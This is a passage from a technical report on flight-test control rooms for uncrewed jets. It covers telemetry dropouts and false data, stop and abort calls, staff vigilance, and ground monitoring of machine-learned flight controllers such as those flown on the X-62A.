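| Through low-orbit satellites | Low tens of milliseconds (median, good conditions) | Satellite operators' documents and independent network measurements |

The geostationary figure covers one trip up to the satellite and down again. If commands to the aircraft follow the same route, the two trips take almost half a second, not counting processing at the ground stations or the time people need to think about the problem. Low-orbit satellites avoid most of this delay, but Agte and colleagues regard their use for range safety as unsettled. A moving aircraft has to switch from one satellite to the next, and range authorities haven't decided how to certify a commercial service for this use. A safety case also needs the delay in the worst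 second of a flight, which a median doesn't show.

The delay of a satellite link hardly matters for a slow hazard, such as the overheating engine in the earlier example, as long as the link doesn't drop out for a minute.

### Missing data and false data

An obvious gap in the telemetry is a fairly safe kind of failure, because the team stops the test when it can no longer monitor a safety-of-flight parameter. False data are more dangerous, because an engineer who sees a steady, believable number has no reason to stop the test.

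| Cause | How it shows | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe blocks the antenna | Short gaps that recur at similar bank angles and headings | Antennas above and below; a second receiving site |
| Reflected signals | Rapid dips in signal strength and bursts of wild values | Receivers in different places; an error check in each frame |
| Distance or terrain | Signal fades gradually, or vanishes behind a ridge | Flight-path planning; extra receiving sites or a relay |
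| Interference | Errors that don't match the aircraft's distance or attitude | Coordinated frequencies; listening to the band before take-off |
| Failed sensor | One reading sticks, drifts or disagrees with related ones | Comparison with a different kind of sensor |
| Frozen display | Readings stop changing, including their normal jitter | A clock showing the age of the latest data |
| Wrong display or calibration file | Believable but wrong values from the start | Version checks; comparison with known values on the ground |

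Even with two antennas, the aircraft's own structure can weaken the signal that reaches the ground. The Range Commanders Council describes a typical arrangement in which the bottom antenna gets 80 to 90 percent of the transmitter's power and the top one gets the rest. The uneven split prevents complete signal loss when a ground station receives both antennas at once, as it often can. Two equally strong signals would cancel each other completely if their waves arrived exactly out of step, whereas a 90/10 split leaves about 40 percent of the total power in the worst case. However, when a wing or the fuselage hides the bottom antenna, the ground receives only the weak signal from the top one.

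At long range, even a gentle bank towards the ground station can turn the aircraft's belly antenna away from it. From an aircraft 60 kilometres away at 10,000 feet, the station lies only about 3 degrees below the horizontal. A pilot can plan turns in the other direction, but mission autonomy chooses its own, so the team should check that the top antenna alone provides a strong enough signal at the far edge of the test area. Otherwise, the data may drop out in the hardest turns, when the engineers most want to see the structural loads.

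Reflections are a particular problem at Edwards because its lake bed is large and flat. The Council's handbook reports test flights in which the main reflected signal had 70 to 96 percent of the amplitude of the direct one. When the two arrive exactly out of step, only 4 to 30 percent of the direct signal's amplitude remains, which is less than a tenth of its power. The signal fades and recovers as the aircraft moves because, at 1,500 MHz, the wavelength is 20 centimetres, and a change of just 10 centimetres in the difference between the two path lengths can make the signals cancel instead of reinforcing each other.

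A weakening signal can corrupt individual bits before it disappears. If a reading runs from 0 to 4,095, one wrong bit can change it by as much as 2,048, which looks like a violent jolt on a graph. IRIG 106 allows an extra code at the end of each frame that lets the ground station detect most of these errors and discard the frame. The range must agree to its use, and it is worth requesting if a false spike could make the team abort a test. The code cannot detect a bad sensor because it only checks that the bits arrived as the aircraft sent them.

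A backup stream has a similar weakness. It helps if one transmitter or decoder fails, but not if something both streams depend on fails. In August 2020 the T-7A control room at Edwards lost its telemetry and cockpit audio twice in one mission, for 31 seconds and then for 3 minutes 36 seconds, although the system sent two streams across the network. The engineers could still talk to St Louis and report the loss. They never found the cause, and Aronoff reports no other dropouts in the 56 missions flown by April 2022.

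Those two gaps also show how a delay indicator can mislead. Aronoff writes that the team had never seen a delay above 500 milliseconds, so its measurement evidently did not count the minutes in which no data arrived. An indicator that updates only when a packet arrives will keep showing its last healthy value during a total loss. A control room needs a separate clock that counts the time since data last arrived, and the displays should grey out or blank any reading that is too old.

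Even that clock can miss a value that froze on the aircraft. If an onboard computer stops updating the airspeed but keeps transmitting the last number, every frame arrives on time and the frame counter runs normally. Real measurements nearly always vary a little, so a perfectly constant reading suggests a frozen value. Engineers can also have the computer send its own counter with its readings. If that counter stops, the computer has stopped, even if the radio link is working.

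The best protection against a failed sensor is to compare its readings with a source that would fail differently. For example, an altimeter relies on the static port, a small opening through which the aircraft measures outside air pressure. If the port is blocked, the altimeter stays near the height at which the blockage occurred, even as the aircraft descends. A second altimeter connected to the same port will show the same wrong height, and the agreement may make engineers more confident in it. GPS height or the range's tracking radar would expose the fault.

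The same reasoning applies to the autonomy software's sensors. If telemetry contains only the height the software is using, a faulty sensor gives both the software and the control room the wrong height, and the flight looks normal on every screen until the aircraft hits the ground. Telemetry should therefore include at least one measurement each of height, speed and position from a source outside the software's navigation.

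## Running the control room

A correct, timely reading helps only if someone acts on it. In a control room, this usually involves two or three people, who use set phrases because improvised ones take longer to say and are easier to misunderstand. Some of these phrases come from piloted testing and are poorly suited to an uncrewed jet.

### One test point, call by call

Suppose an uncrewed jet has to fly a 4 g turn at 350 knots and 15,000 feet while a structures engineer watches the strain at the wing root. (These numbers are invented.) The sequence below combines phrases from the USAF Test Pilot School's *Flight Test Brevity Codes* and the Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Telemetry Control Room and Radio Communications*, a guideline based on experience across the industry.

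1. The test conductor announces the next test point, with its height and speed, and the remote operator orders the jet there. The engineers check their readings and give a thumbs-up, which lets everyone answer at once without talking.
2. When the jet is steady, the operator reports "on condition".
3. The conductor says "cleared to maneuver", and the operator repeats the clearance.
4. The operator starts the turn. The structures engineer watches the strain, and the conductor watches a few chosen parameters as well.
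5. If the strain approaches its test limit, the engineer tells the conductor, who calls for the turn to stop. Otherwise the turn runs to its end.
6. On the call "recover", the operator returns the jet to steady, level flight.
7. The conductor says "stand by" while the engineers decide whether the data are usable and whether the next point looks safe.
8. The conductor declares the point complete or asks for a repeat, then gives the next clearance.

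The conductor has to give the clearance in step 3 at the right moment. If it comes while the jet is still setting up, people may disagree about whether the test point has begun. The USAF Test Pilot School warns that if it comes late, the crew wastes fuel or starts without it. If "point complete" comes too early, the crew may stop a manoeuvre whose last few seconds mattered.

During the turn, the conductor may also ask for a small correction. The school recommends naming the correction ("decrease g") instead of telling the pilot to watch the g, since a pilot who has let a value drift has probably stopped looking at it. A pilot can respond by easing the stick slightly, but the operator of a semi-autonomous jet may have no command that changes a turn from 4.2 g to 4.0 g, and may have to stop the manoeuvre. A team can find such gaps before the flight by listing each call with the command the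 operator will send in response.

"Stand by" needs this check more than most calls. The Society of Flight Test Engineers uses it to mean staying at the current flight conditions and not starting the next step. The Test Pilot School uses it to mean only that a fuller answer is coming, and has a separate call, "hold", for maintaining conditions. Under either definition, the call doesn't affect mission autonomy until the operator sends an order, so the jet may carry on with its task while the control room waits. The 53rd Wing's *Complex Test Mission Preparation and Control* (2021, amended by the wing in March 2026), an Air Force instruction for operational tests, includes a more suitable call, "loiter", which means slowing to the speed that gives the longest endurance and waiting for instructions.

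Before an irreversible step, such as a weapon release, the conductor may count "five, four, three" and leave the last two numbers silent so that anyone can call an abort. This works only if the conductor releases the transmit key after "three", because holding it down blocks the channel.

### Who may stop the test

Edwards Air Force Base gives several people the power to stop a test, and its instruction has no rule letting one of them overrule another's stop. The table covers the main roles.

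| Person | Job during the test | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Test director | Supervises the room, checks that everyone is qualified, makes the final choice between options | Can stop a test point or the mission |
| Test conductor | Speaks to the crew, sets the pace, gives clearances | Can stop a test point; defers to the director on other decisions where appropriate |
| Discipline engineer | Watches one system; reports failed readings and approaching limits | Recommends a stop to the conductor |
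| Test pilot or remote operator | Operates the aircraft and carries out the test points | Can stop a test point or the mission for safety of flight |
| Duty pilot | Advises the crew on emergencies and workarounds | Recommends a stop |
| Chase crew | Inspects the test aircraft and helps in an emergency | Recommends a stop; can take control if equipped |
| Range safety officer | Protects the public | Can cancel or end the mission |

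The director also has an emergency line to the pilot, in case the conductor is unavailable or has misunderstood something. On simple missions, one person may do both jobs. That saves a seat, but the person supervising the room then also handles the most radio traffic.

The engineer's authority to stop a test is less clear than the table suggests. The Edwards instruction lets anyone in the room recommend a stop to the conductor. It also allows "test team personnel" to make extra calls that direct the crew to stop and recover when safety of flight requires it, without specifying which personnel. The 53rd Wing's rule is clearer because it lets any member of the aircrew or control room abort a test when safety of flight is a concern. The Society of Flight Test Engineers allows an engineer to make an abort call on the radio only if the team arranged this at the briefing and the engineer sits where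 they can transmit.

This choice affects how hard the team can fly the aircraft. In the earlier example of a turn in which the load rises by 1 g per second, a response time of 1.5 seconds gave a test limit of 5.1 g. If letting the engineer call the abort directly saves half a second, the limit rises to 5.6 g. But an engineer who watches only one system may abort because of a bad sensor. A false abort usually means repeating one test point, so direct authority makes sense for the few readings that change quickly. Abort calls based on slower readings, such as engine temperature, can go through the conductor, who may know something the engineer doesn't.

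### Three words for stopping

The Test Pilot School notes that people often disagree about what "terminate", "abort" and "knock it off" mean, and it tells each team to define the terms before flying. The three sets of guidance also differ on these terms.

| Call | Edwards Air Force Base | 53rd Wing | Society of Flight Test Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | The aircraft is about to exceed the manoeuvre's limits; begin the planned recovery immediately | Urgent; stop manoeuvring as appropriate and make weapons safe | Emergency; stop and return to safe flight as soon as possible |
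| Knock it off | A dangerous situation is developing; all aircraft stop manoeuvring, establish safe flight and separate their paths | Normally for aircrew only; stop manoeuvring for safety | No safety concern; stop the test by normal means |
| Terminate | Continuing won't give the desired result; stop the manoeuvre (piloted aircraft only, and never in weapons tests) | Stop the planned manoeuvre; less urgent than the other two calls | Destroy or disable the vehicle |

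"Abort" is fairly safe to use because everyone treats it as urgent, but "knock it off" can be misunderstood because its meaning varies. An Edwards crew that hears it must stop manoeuvring and work out where every other aircraft is. Under the society's guideline, the crew doesn't have to change its flight conditions, and the usual reasons for the call include a badly flown test point or a loss of data.

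If a company engineer who learned the society's version says "knock it off" because a data channel has failed, an Edwards crew breaks up its formation unnecessarily and the team loses a test point. The opposite mistake is much worse. If a controller who learned the Edwards version makes the call because two jets are converging, a crew that follows the society's version may stop the test but keep its heading. Programmes that mix company and Air Force staff, as the CCA programme does, should expect people in the same control room to use both versions.

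"Terminate" has the widest range of meanings. In a piloted test at Edwards, it is a mild call, often meaning only that the aircraft missed its planned speed and should try again. The 53rd Wing's examples of reasons to call it include bad weather and a telemetry dropout. On a range that uses destruct equipment, an engineer who says "terminate" on a shared channel because a strain gauge has failed could seem to be asking for a healthy jet to be destroyed. A range safety officer would presumably look for other evidence before acting, but the team shouldn't rely on that.

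Edwards bans this call in tests of remotely piloted aircraft and leaves each unit to choose its own replacement. The 53rd Wing has no such ban, although its instruction covers remotely operated aircraft and has special calls for drones. Like Edwards, it lets the range safety officer "terminate" missions. Someone who moves between the two organisations with the same jet would have to change vocabulary.

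"Stop test", which the society offers as an alternative to "knock it off", is a good replacement because it has no second meaning in any of these lists. "Knock it off" would be a poor one at Edwards, where it signals danger. An uncrewed team might then use three calls, each tied to one order that it has tested:

- "Stop test": cancel the manoeuvre and hold height and heading.
- "Abort": reduce the load, level the wings and climb to a safe height.
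- "Knock it off": do the same, and move away from other aircraft along a path agreed beforehand.

In the Test Pilot School's example of a stop call, each aircraft repeats the word with its own call sign, which confirms that every pilot has heard it. Whoever made the call then gives the reason. With an uncrewed jet, the reply confirms only that the operator has heard the call, so an engineer should also check the telemetry and announce that the manoeuvre has stopped.

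The school also advises that saying the wrong word in an emergency is better than saying nothing. "Terminate" is surely the exception on a range with destruct equipment, which is another reason to practise the replacement until people say it without thinking.

### Losing data and taking control

The team at Edwards ends a test when it can no longer monitor a safety-of-flight parameter, or when the data suggest that the next test point may exceed a limit. The team must also stop if it loses a safety-of-test parameter named in the safety plan, if the aircraft exceeds one of its limits, or if the pilot or test director judges that an unexpected event compromises safety.

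The data-loss rule doesn't specify how long a reading must be missing before it applies. Losing one frame in a stream of hundreds per second is harmless, but an entire overload could go unseen during two seconds without data. The safety plan should set a time limit for each parameter, as the T-7A team did for late data.

The rule also doesn't specify how urgently to stop. According to the Society of Flight Test Engineers, that depends on what the team has lost. If the dropout only spoils the results, the radio operator calls "stop test" or "knock it off". If the team can no longer confirm that the flight is safe, the call is "abort". For an uncrewed jet, the fault that blocks telemetry may also block the command link, in which case the order to stop won't arrive. The data-loss rule then offers no protection unless the jet will stop on its own.

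The rule on unexpected events depends on someone's opinion, so it is hard to apply to software that chooses its own manoeuvres. It names only the pilot and the test director, so an engineer who understands the software and dislikes what it is doing must persuade one of them, or the conductor, within the time available. The team could save some of that time by listing a few behaviours before the flight that will always count as unexpected, such as turning towards the chase aircraft.

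The Edwards rule described earlier lets the remote pilot or an equipped chase crew take control without the control room's agreement. The 53rd Wing has nearly the same rule. Neither instruction describes how the control room learns that someone has taken control. Without a call such as "I have control" and a display of who is commanding the jet, engineers could attribute a person's flying to the software, or the conductor could clear a test point for software that is no longer flying the jet.

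### Duty hours and rehearsal

At Edwards, essential control-room staff must have 12 hours of rest before duty, and their duty day normally lasts no more than 12 hours, counted until the engine stops or the test ends. A commander can extend it to 14 hours if one person monitors a set of parameters alone, or to 18 hours if at least two people share the set. Everyone in the room must have avoided alcohol for 12 hours, and personal phones must be off. The 53rd Wing requires 10 hours of rest for the test director, the conductor and anyone who monitors safety-of-flight data. It also allows the duty day to be extended from 12 to 18 hours.

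These rules limit the length of the workday, but not how long someone can spend at a console without a break. Edwards only asks teams to consider rotating people on long missions.

Edwards recommends holding a dress rehearsal in the actual control room before a test programme starts, using as much of the real data system as possible. Simulators are optional. The 53rd Wing requires new test directors and conductors to complete at least two supervised control-room missions before they work alone.

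A technically sound rehearsal can still fail to show how people behave. At a Flight Test Safety Committee workshop, a former chief of safety at Edwards showed a training film the base made in the early 1990s. In the staged scenario, a propulsion engineer notices erratic pressure in an F-16's engine. He asks a colleague whether to mention it, and the colleague replies that speaking up last time earned a rebuke. The engineer stays silent, the conductor clears another test point, and the engine fails during the manoeuvre.

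Real teams do similar things. On the January 1995 flight that ended in the loss of an X-31 research aircraft, engineers moved their headsets aside to talk to the people next to them, so the rest of the room couldn't hear the discussion. The former safety chief argued that slides and lectures don't break such habits. He wanted teams to connect a simulator to a control room and have the engineers work through a staged problem together.

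For an autonomous jet, the rehearsal should use the software version that will fly and include unannounced faults, such as a frozen airspeed reading or an unexpected turn. It can also measure how long the control-room team takes to give an order after the first sign of trouble. If that takes 2.5 seconds instead of the 1.5 assumed in the earlier example, the test limit has to fall from 5.1 g to 4.1 g. The measured time is probably shorter than it would be in a real flight, because people in a rehearsal expect something to go wrong.

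### How well people keep watch

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment on long, uneventful watches. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. The task was difficult only because almost nothing happened, but people missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

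*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings et al., 2013) describes an experiment closer to a remote operator's job. Participants supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours, with a task to perform only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. Even four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time, but they apparently still did well because they looked back often enough to catch important events. Requiring complete concentration for four hours is probably unrealistic, and a team might do better to plan for regular checks.

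Staying attentive during a traditional test flight is fairly easy because each manoeuvre is short and everyone knows when it will start. Safety-of-flight parameters are harder to monitor because someone must also watch them between test points, and long autonomous missions, like the four-hour YFQ-42A flight described earlier, involve more of this waiting. Edwards allows for displays that give a clear warning when a value passes its limit, but these don't help with a plausible wrong reading or a strange decision by the software. Noticing those requires a person who is still paying attention, so rotating engineers every half hour or so seems a reasonable precaution, provided nobody changes seats during a manoeuvre.

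Attention also depends on how much people trust the system. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, examined about 200 hours of tests of a two-seat light aircraft from 2021 to 2023. Software from the Canadian company Ribbit could taxi, take off, cruise and land the aircraft, with a safety pilot aboard or a remote pilot at a ground station. Three test engineers and two test pilots later reviewed cockpit video, flight displays and graphs from their own flights. They rated their trust from 0 to 1, along with how much trust they had needed to let the software continue. The paper's model predicts that people will step in when their trust is below the level they need.

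The level of trust needed in the software was low during taxi, rose through take-off and was highest on landing. During take-off, the test pilot kept a hand over the disengage switch, and a sudden nose-down movement just after lift-off was stressful even when it was safe. In cruise, trust grew slowly as the software consistently flew more precisely than the pilot.

Pilots' trust in the software didn't always match its performance. They sometimes taxied the aircraft themselves because the software was slower than they liked, while the engineers saw it working as designed. In test manoeuvres that rock the aircraft at increasing frequencies, pilots accepted larger movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control.

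The study is a useful description but weak evidence, because only five people took part, they rated their trust from memory and recordings, and the tests had a different purpose. Most of the authors worked for Ribbit. The paper includes example curves but no statistical analysis, and it doesn't compare trust aboard the aircraft with trust at the ground station. That comparison would matter for a CCA prototype, because its operator can't feel the movements that made these pilots reach for the switch. The study didn't measure attention, so it can't show whether people watched less carefully as their trust grew in cruise. A team should assume that they might, especially because it learns little from an hour of smooth cruise about how the software will handle the next landing.

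### One supervisor for several aircraft

Companies and air forces would like one person to supervise several aircraft. Wisk (2026), a Boeing subsidiary developing an air taxi without a cockpit, announced in July 2026 that it and NASA had simulated one ground supervisor managing three autonomous aircraft. They connected Wisk's laboratory to an airport simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Air traffic controllers provided by NASA spoke to Wisk's supervisors using existing tools and procedures, while the simulated aircraft followed fixed routes between two airfields about 65 kilometres apart.

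The simulation lasted four days. According to Brinkmann, who reported on it for an aerospace magazine, some scenarios included a missed approach and a landing elsewhere, and some gave the supervisor more than one emergency at a time. The teams measured response times, delays in completing tasks, and awareness of the situation. They also measured workload with two standard questionnaires: NASA's Task Load Index, which covers factors such as mental demand and time pressure, and the Bedford scale, which measures how much spare capacity a person had.

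Wisk has announced that the ratio is feasible but hasn't published the results behind that conclusion. Its announcement omits response times, workload scores, error counts and the number of supervisors who took part. The company also declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated. According to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight*, Wisk considers the ratio essential to affordable air taxis, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Until Wisk or NASA releases the measurements, the simulation mainly shows that the two organisations could run such an exercise.

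Other research suggests that one person could supervise three aircraft under good conditions. NASA researchers reported in January 2026 that more than four could overwhelm one person, although one of them told Aerospace America that the results might not apply to every type of aircraft. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes simulations in which pilots successfully supervised four aircraft, even in complex situations. Their performance fell when they had to detect and avoid other air traffic, especially when two aircraft entered the area at once from distant places.

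Research presented to a NASA-sponsored working group in 2025 found that the need to communicate affected operators' workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did, Commercial UAV News reported. Test flying involves a lot of communication because the remote operator has to deal with the conductor, the chase crew and air traffic control while checking what the software is doing. A ratio of aircraft to operators that works for air taxis on fixed routes could therefore be too high for experimental jets.

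The working group is looking for the smallest number of people who can oversee many aircraft without being overloaded or underloaded, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026). A test team can reduce overload by letting only one jet manoeuvre while the others hold, and by keeping a second operator ready to take over any jet that gets into trouble. It also has to consider software faults, because identical jets run identical software and may all misbehave at the same moment. A supervisor who could handle one such emergency would then have to handle several at once.

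## Monitoring a learned controller from the ground

A learned controller is flight or mission software whose behaviour comes from machine learning instead of written rules. Telemetry can show what an aircraft with such a controller is doing as accurately as for any other aircraft, but it is much less useful for predicting what the software will do next and gives almost no indication of why the software behaves as it does.

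Developers usually make these controllers with reinforcement learning, in which a neural network flies thousands or millions of simulated missions while a training program adjusts the numbers inside it to earn a higher score. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finished networks are usually small, with two to six internal layers of 32 to 512 units each, and that a trained network typically gives the same output for the same input. Engineers who have recorded the inputs can therefore reproduce a decision after the flight. However, reproducing a decision doesn't explain it, because none of the network's numbers has a label such as "avoid the ground".

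### Normal readings and the wrong goal

In autumn 2025, learned controllers, which developers call agents, flew the X-62A in missile-evasion tests. An engineer in the front seat told Aerospace America that one agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats. Anyone watching the bank angle would have expected a right turn, and a chase pilot who moved left to make room could have ended up in the jet's path.

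That manoeuvre at least looked odd. A more difficult case is one in which the flight looks normal. Suppose an uncrewed jet has to intercept a target drone while a chase aircraft watches from 30,000 feet away, and the controller mistakes the chase aircraft for the target. The jet makes a smooth 3 g turn at its planned height and speed. Its engine temperature and wing strain are normal, and it stays inside its airspace. If the jet closes at 300 feet per second and the separation limit is 1,000 feet, nearly 97 seconds pass before any reading breaks a limit. The control room could discover the mistake much earlier if telemetry included the target the software had selected. (All these numbers are invented.)

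A learned controller can also keep pursuing a target after it has reached it. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes tests in which a small aircraft flew six times at a stationary virtual target. The training simulation had always ended when the aircraft reached the target, but the real flights continued, which put the aircraft in a situation its training had never covered. In three of the six runs, the aircraft intercepted the target, flew past it and then manoeuvred aggressively to get it back in view. A test card for a learned controller should therefore specify what ends the test point and what takes control at that moment.

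At another point in the same tests, the throttle dropped as soon as the controller took over, then returned to full after 0.7 seconds. A graph of throttle position would show this, but an engineer could not tell from it whether the controller was making a sensible adjustment or reacting to a bad input.

### The Air Combat Evolution flights

Much of the public record on learned controllers in fighter-sized aircraft comes from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2019. Its agents first fought in simulators, where the winner of a 2020 competition beat an experienced F-16 pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the agents' first flights on the X-62A in early December 2022. Four developers supplied agents, which fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons.

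The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, including tests of its own agents for combat beyond visual range. An official from the laboratory's programme said the team could update AFRL's agents using flight data and fly them again within hours, and credited this to the X-62A's safety trips, which disconnect the software automatically. ACE's developers also revised their agents between flights.

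In September 2023, ACE agents flew against a crewed F-16. They started with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). That was probably their combined closing speed, at which they would close 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds.

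Kohler also reports more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes across 21 test flights, an average of about 4,800 per flight. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* gives the same total for December 2022 to September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 flights before the dogfights. Either way, the last agents flew with software very different from the first. The number of changed lines is a poor measure of changed behaviour, because retraining a network can alter its response to almost any situation without changing any ordinary code.

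AIN's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent flying the X-62A used an infrared sensor to complete 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 trainer in eight flights. A companion programme tested "enhanced autonomy safety rules".

### The unused safety switch

Kohler writes that the safety pilots never needed the disconnect switch during the dogfights. The programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pilots never had to take control away from the AI during the flights leading up to them.

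The people in the aircraft could disconnect the software but apparently never felt they needed to, which is useful evidence because dogfighting is dangerous even between human pilots. It also suggests that the team chose a sensible build-up and filtered out bad agents in simulation.

However, the statement covers only one way of stopping the software. The announcement does not include the number of safety trips or how often someone called "knock it off" to end an engagement early. The statement could therefore be true even if the agent repeatedly ran into an onboard limit.

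The number of dogfights matters too, and Kohler doesn't give it. If an event happens in none of 30 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 300 trials without the event, the upper limit would be about 1 percent. These figures assume that every trial tested the same software, but ACE's trials did not.

The statement can't be applied to an uncrewed jet either, because a safety pilot, who can act at once, may tolerate a manoeuvre that a cautious control room would stop. Anyone judging a similar claim about an uncrewed aircraft should ask for the number of test points, the number and causes of automatic disconnections, and the smallest margin reached for each limit.

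### Rule breaches and differences from simulation

Dogfight training has its own safety rules, such as a minimum height and a minimum distance between aircraft. In ACE, these rules were partly handled in software. Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory in Maryland, built the layer that connected every agent to the X-62A. It included training rules, safety protocols, and communication links that gave the pilots and the ground test team a clear picture of the situation. The laboratory doesn't list the signals those links carried.

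According to the Department of Defense update quoted by DefenseScoop, the team developed new ways to train and test agents' compliance with these rules "in advance of formal verification methods". This means the team had no mathematical proof that an agent would obey, so the case for safety depends on how often agents broke the rules in tests.

The public accounts contain safety and performance targets. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, written by one of the company's engineers, describes "near-zero safety violations" as a priority. The criteria for calling "knock it off" included going below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The company also expected its agents to win more than 90 percent of the engagements they began on the offensive and lose fewer than 10 percent of those they began on the defensive. *Autonomy for the World* does not give the number of breaches,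 in simulation or in flight. The programme manager declined to reveal who won the dogfights because the results were classified.

Information about the gap between simulation and flight is also limited. The programme manager quoted earlier mentioned "some differences" but gave no figures. Shield AI says the two do not match one-to-one and gives one example, in which pilots found that an agent closed too aggressively for a gun shot. Engineers added a rule of thumb to its training that tied closing speed to distance, and the company reports immediate improvement. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so an agent could win by flying in a way that would have broken a real jet. The team added these rules before the live flights.

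The missile-evasion tests of 2025 involved more than 100 test points. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) mentions "novel AI monitoring algorithms" that assess how closely an agent's real behaviour matches its simulated behaviour. A control room needs this kind of tool, but the company gives no results for it.

Two other vehicles provide firmer comparisons. One is the NF-15B, a modified F-15 on which NASA tested neural networks that adjusted the flight controls. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues fed a simulator the pilot's recorded control inputs from a flight with a simulated tail failure. The simulated aircraft motion and network outputs closely matched those from the flight, except for one very small yaw signal. The comparison covered a single manoeuvre, with a person making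 the main decisions.

The other vehicle is a small satellite whose learned controller determined where it pointed. Hobbs and colleagues found that its simulated and actual orientation usually differed by less than 5 degrees, with the largest differences while it settled after big rotations. They ran the comparison after the flight, using the satellite's true starting position, because they consider exact prediction beforehand nearly impossible. A single predicted line would therefore disagree with almost every flight, so a control room that compares live flight with simulation should display a band of expected values, with an alarm when the aircraft leaves it.

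### Signals to send down

The software can also transmit data about its own operation. The table lists signals that would help a ground team and how much flight testing each has had.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Flight experience |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Whether the intended controller is flying | NF-15B: selected network and settings on a control-room display |
| Active mode | Whether the learned controller, the ordinary controls or a person is flying | NF-15B: a flag marked the return to ordinary controls |
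| Commanded and achieved motion | Whether the aircraft is following the software | NF-15B: network commands and control-surface positions |
| Distance to each limit | How much room remains | NF-15B: showed when a limit had been exceeded, which is less useful |
| Onboard limit acting | Whether something is overriding the software | NF-15B: warning flags; X-62A: a value from 0 to 1, with a human pilot |
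| Unfamiliar input | Whether the present situation resembles the training | Satellite: calculated from flight data |
| Rate and age of inputs | Whether the software has fresh information | Small interceptor: the team found a mismatch in tests |
| Selected target or next waypoint | What the software is trying to do | No flight result in the accounts above |

The NF-15B is the best precedent because its engineers designed control-room displays for a neural network. The network learned during flight, and *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* dates such flights to 2006. If the aircraft exceeded a limit, the reading turned red and stayed red until the pilot reset a switch, so anyone who looked away during a brief breach could still see that it had happened. Another display flashed if its page stopped receiving new data.

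Engineers could also watch the network's weights, the internal numbers that learning changes. In one simulator evaluation, the aircraft handled well, and its motion did not reveal that several yaw weights kept growing throughout each test. These weights remained small and caused only a slight disturbance when the pilot disconnected the network.

Sending weights to the ground is less useful for a network that finished training before flight, because its weights should never change in the air. Instead, the aircraft can send a short code calculated from the software file, which ground control compares with the code for the approved version. A pre-flight check alone would miss agents loaded after take-off, as X-62A crews have sometimes done.

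Almost any display should show whether an onboard limit is acting. If the software demands 8 g and a limiter holds the jet at 5 g, the load reading is steady and acceptable even though the controller is making a serious mistake. The ground should therefore receive the command both before and after the limiter. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe an onboard limit that calculates a convenient summary, a value from 0, when commands pass unchanged, to 1, when a backup manoeuvre has replaced them. They tested it on the X-62A with a human pilot.

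The interceptor tests show why input rates belong on the list. In early flights, the controller received data 10 to 20 times per second, although it had been trained at 40 to 50. This mismatch could have occurred even if every individual value was correct.

None of this needs much radio capacity. Ten 16-bit signals sent 20 times per second use 3,200 bits per second, the same as the single strain sensor in the earlier example. Even sending the output of every internal unit in a network with six layers of 512 units would take about 1 megabit per second at that rate, a fifth of a 5-megabit stream. It is probably better to record those values aboard and send a summary, since no engineer can read 3,072 changing numbers.

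A controller's intentions are harder to send down. Some controllers choose waypoints or pointing directions and leave the movements to simpler software, so the ground team can see each choice before the vehicle carries it out. A network that directly outputs stick movements may contain no plan to transmit. The team could run a copy of the network in a fast simulation to forecast the next few seconds, but the forecast would be only as good as the simulated aircraft and opponent. This method also works best if the network always produces the same output from the same input. Kohler calls the X-62A's AI "non-deterministic", so a team should check whether its own controller behaves this consistently before relying on a copy.

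### Detecting unfamiliar situations

The evidence that a learned controller works is strongest in situations like those it was trained on. The ground team can measure how unfamiliar the controller's inputs are to detect when the aircraft leaves those situations.

Hobbs and colleagues tested such a measure with the satellite. The controller had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of its assigned direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The team used simulated flights to fit a statistical model that linked activity inside the neural network to its success at both tasks. The model outputs a performance prediction and an outlier score, which rises when the activity differs from anything in the simulated flights.

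On data from the real flight, predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds. This gave nearly six minutes of warning before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. The outlier score stayed low throughout.

The early warning is encouraging, but it comes from one event on a slow-moving vehicle, and the paper gives no false alarm rate. The satellite missed its pointing requirement because it was correctly turning away from the Sun, so a fall in predicted performance does not necessarily mean the software is failing. Because the situation was familiar, the flight did not test whether the outlier score rises in unfamiliar ones.

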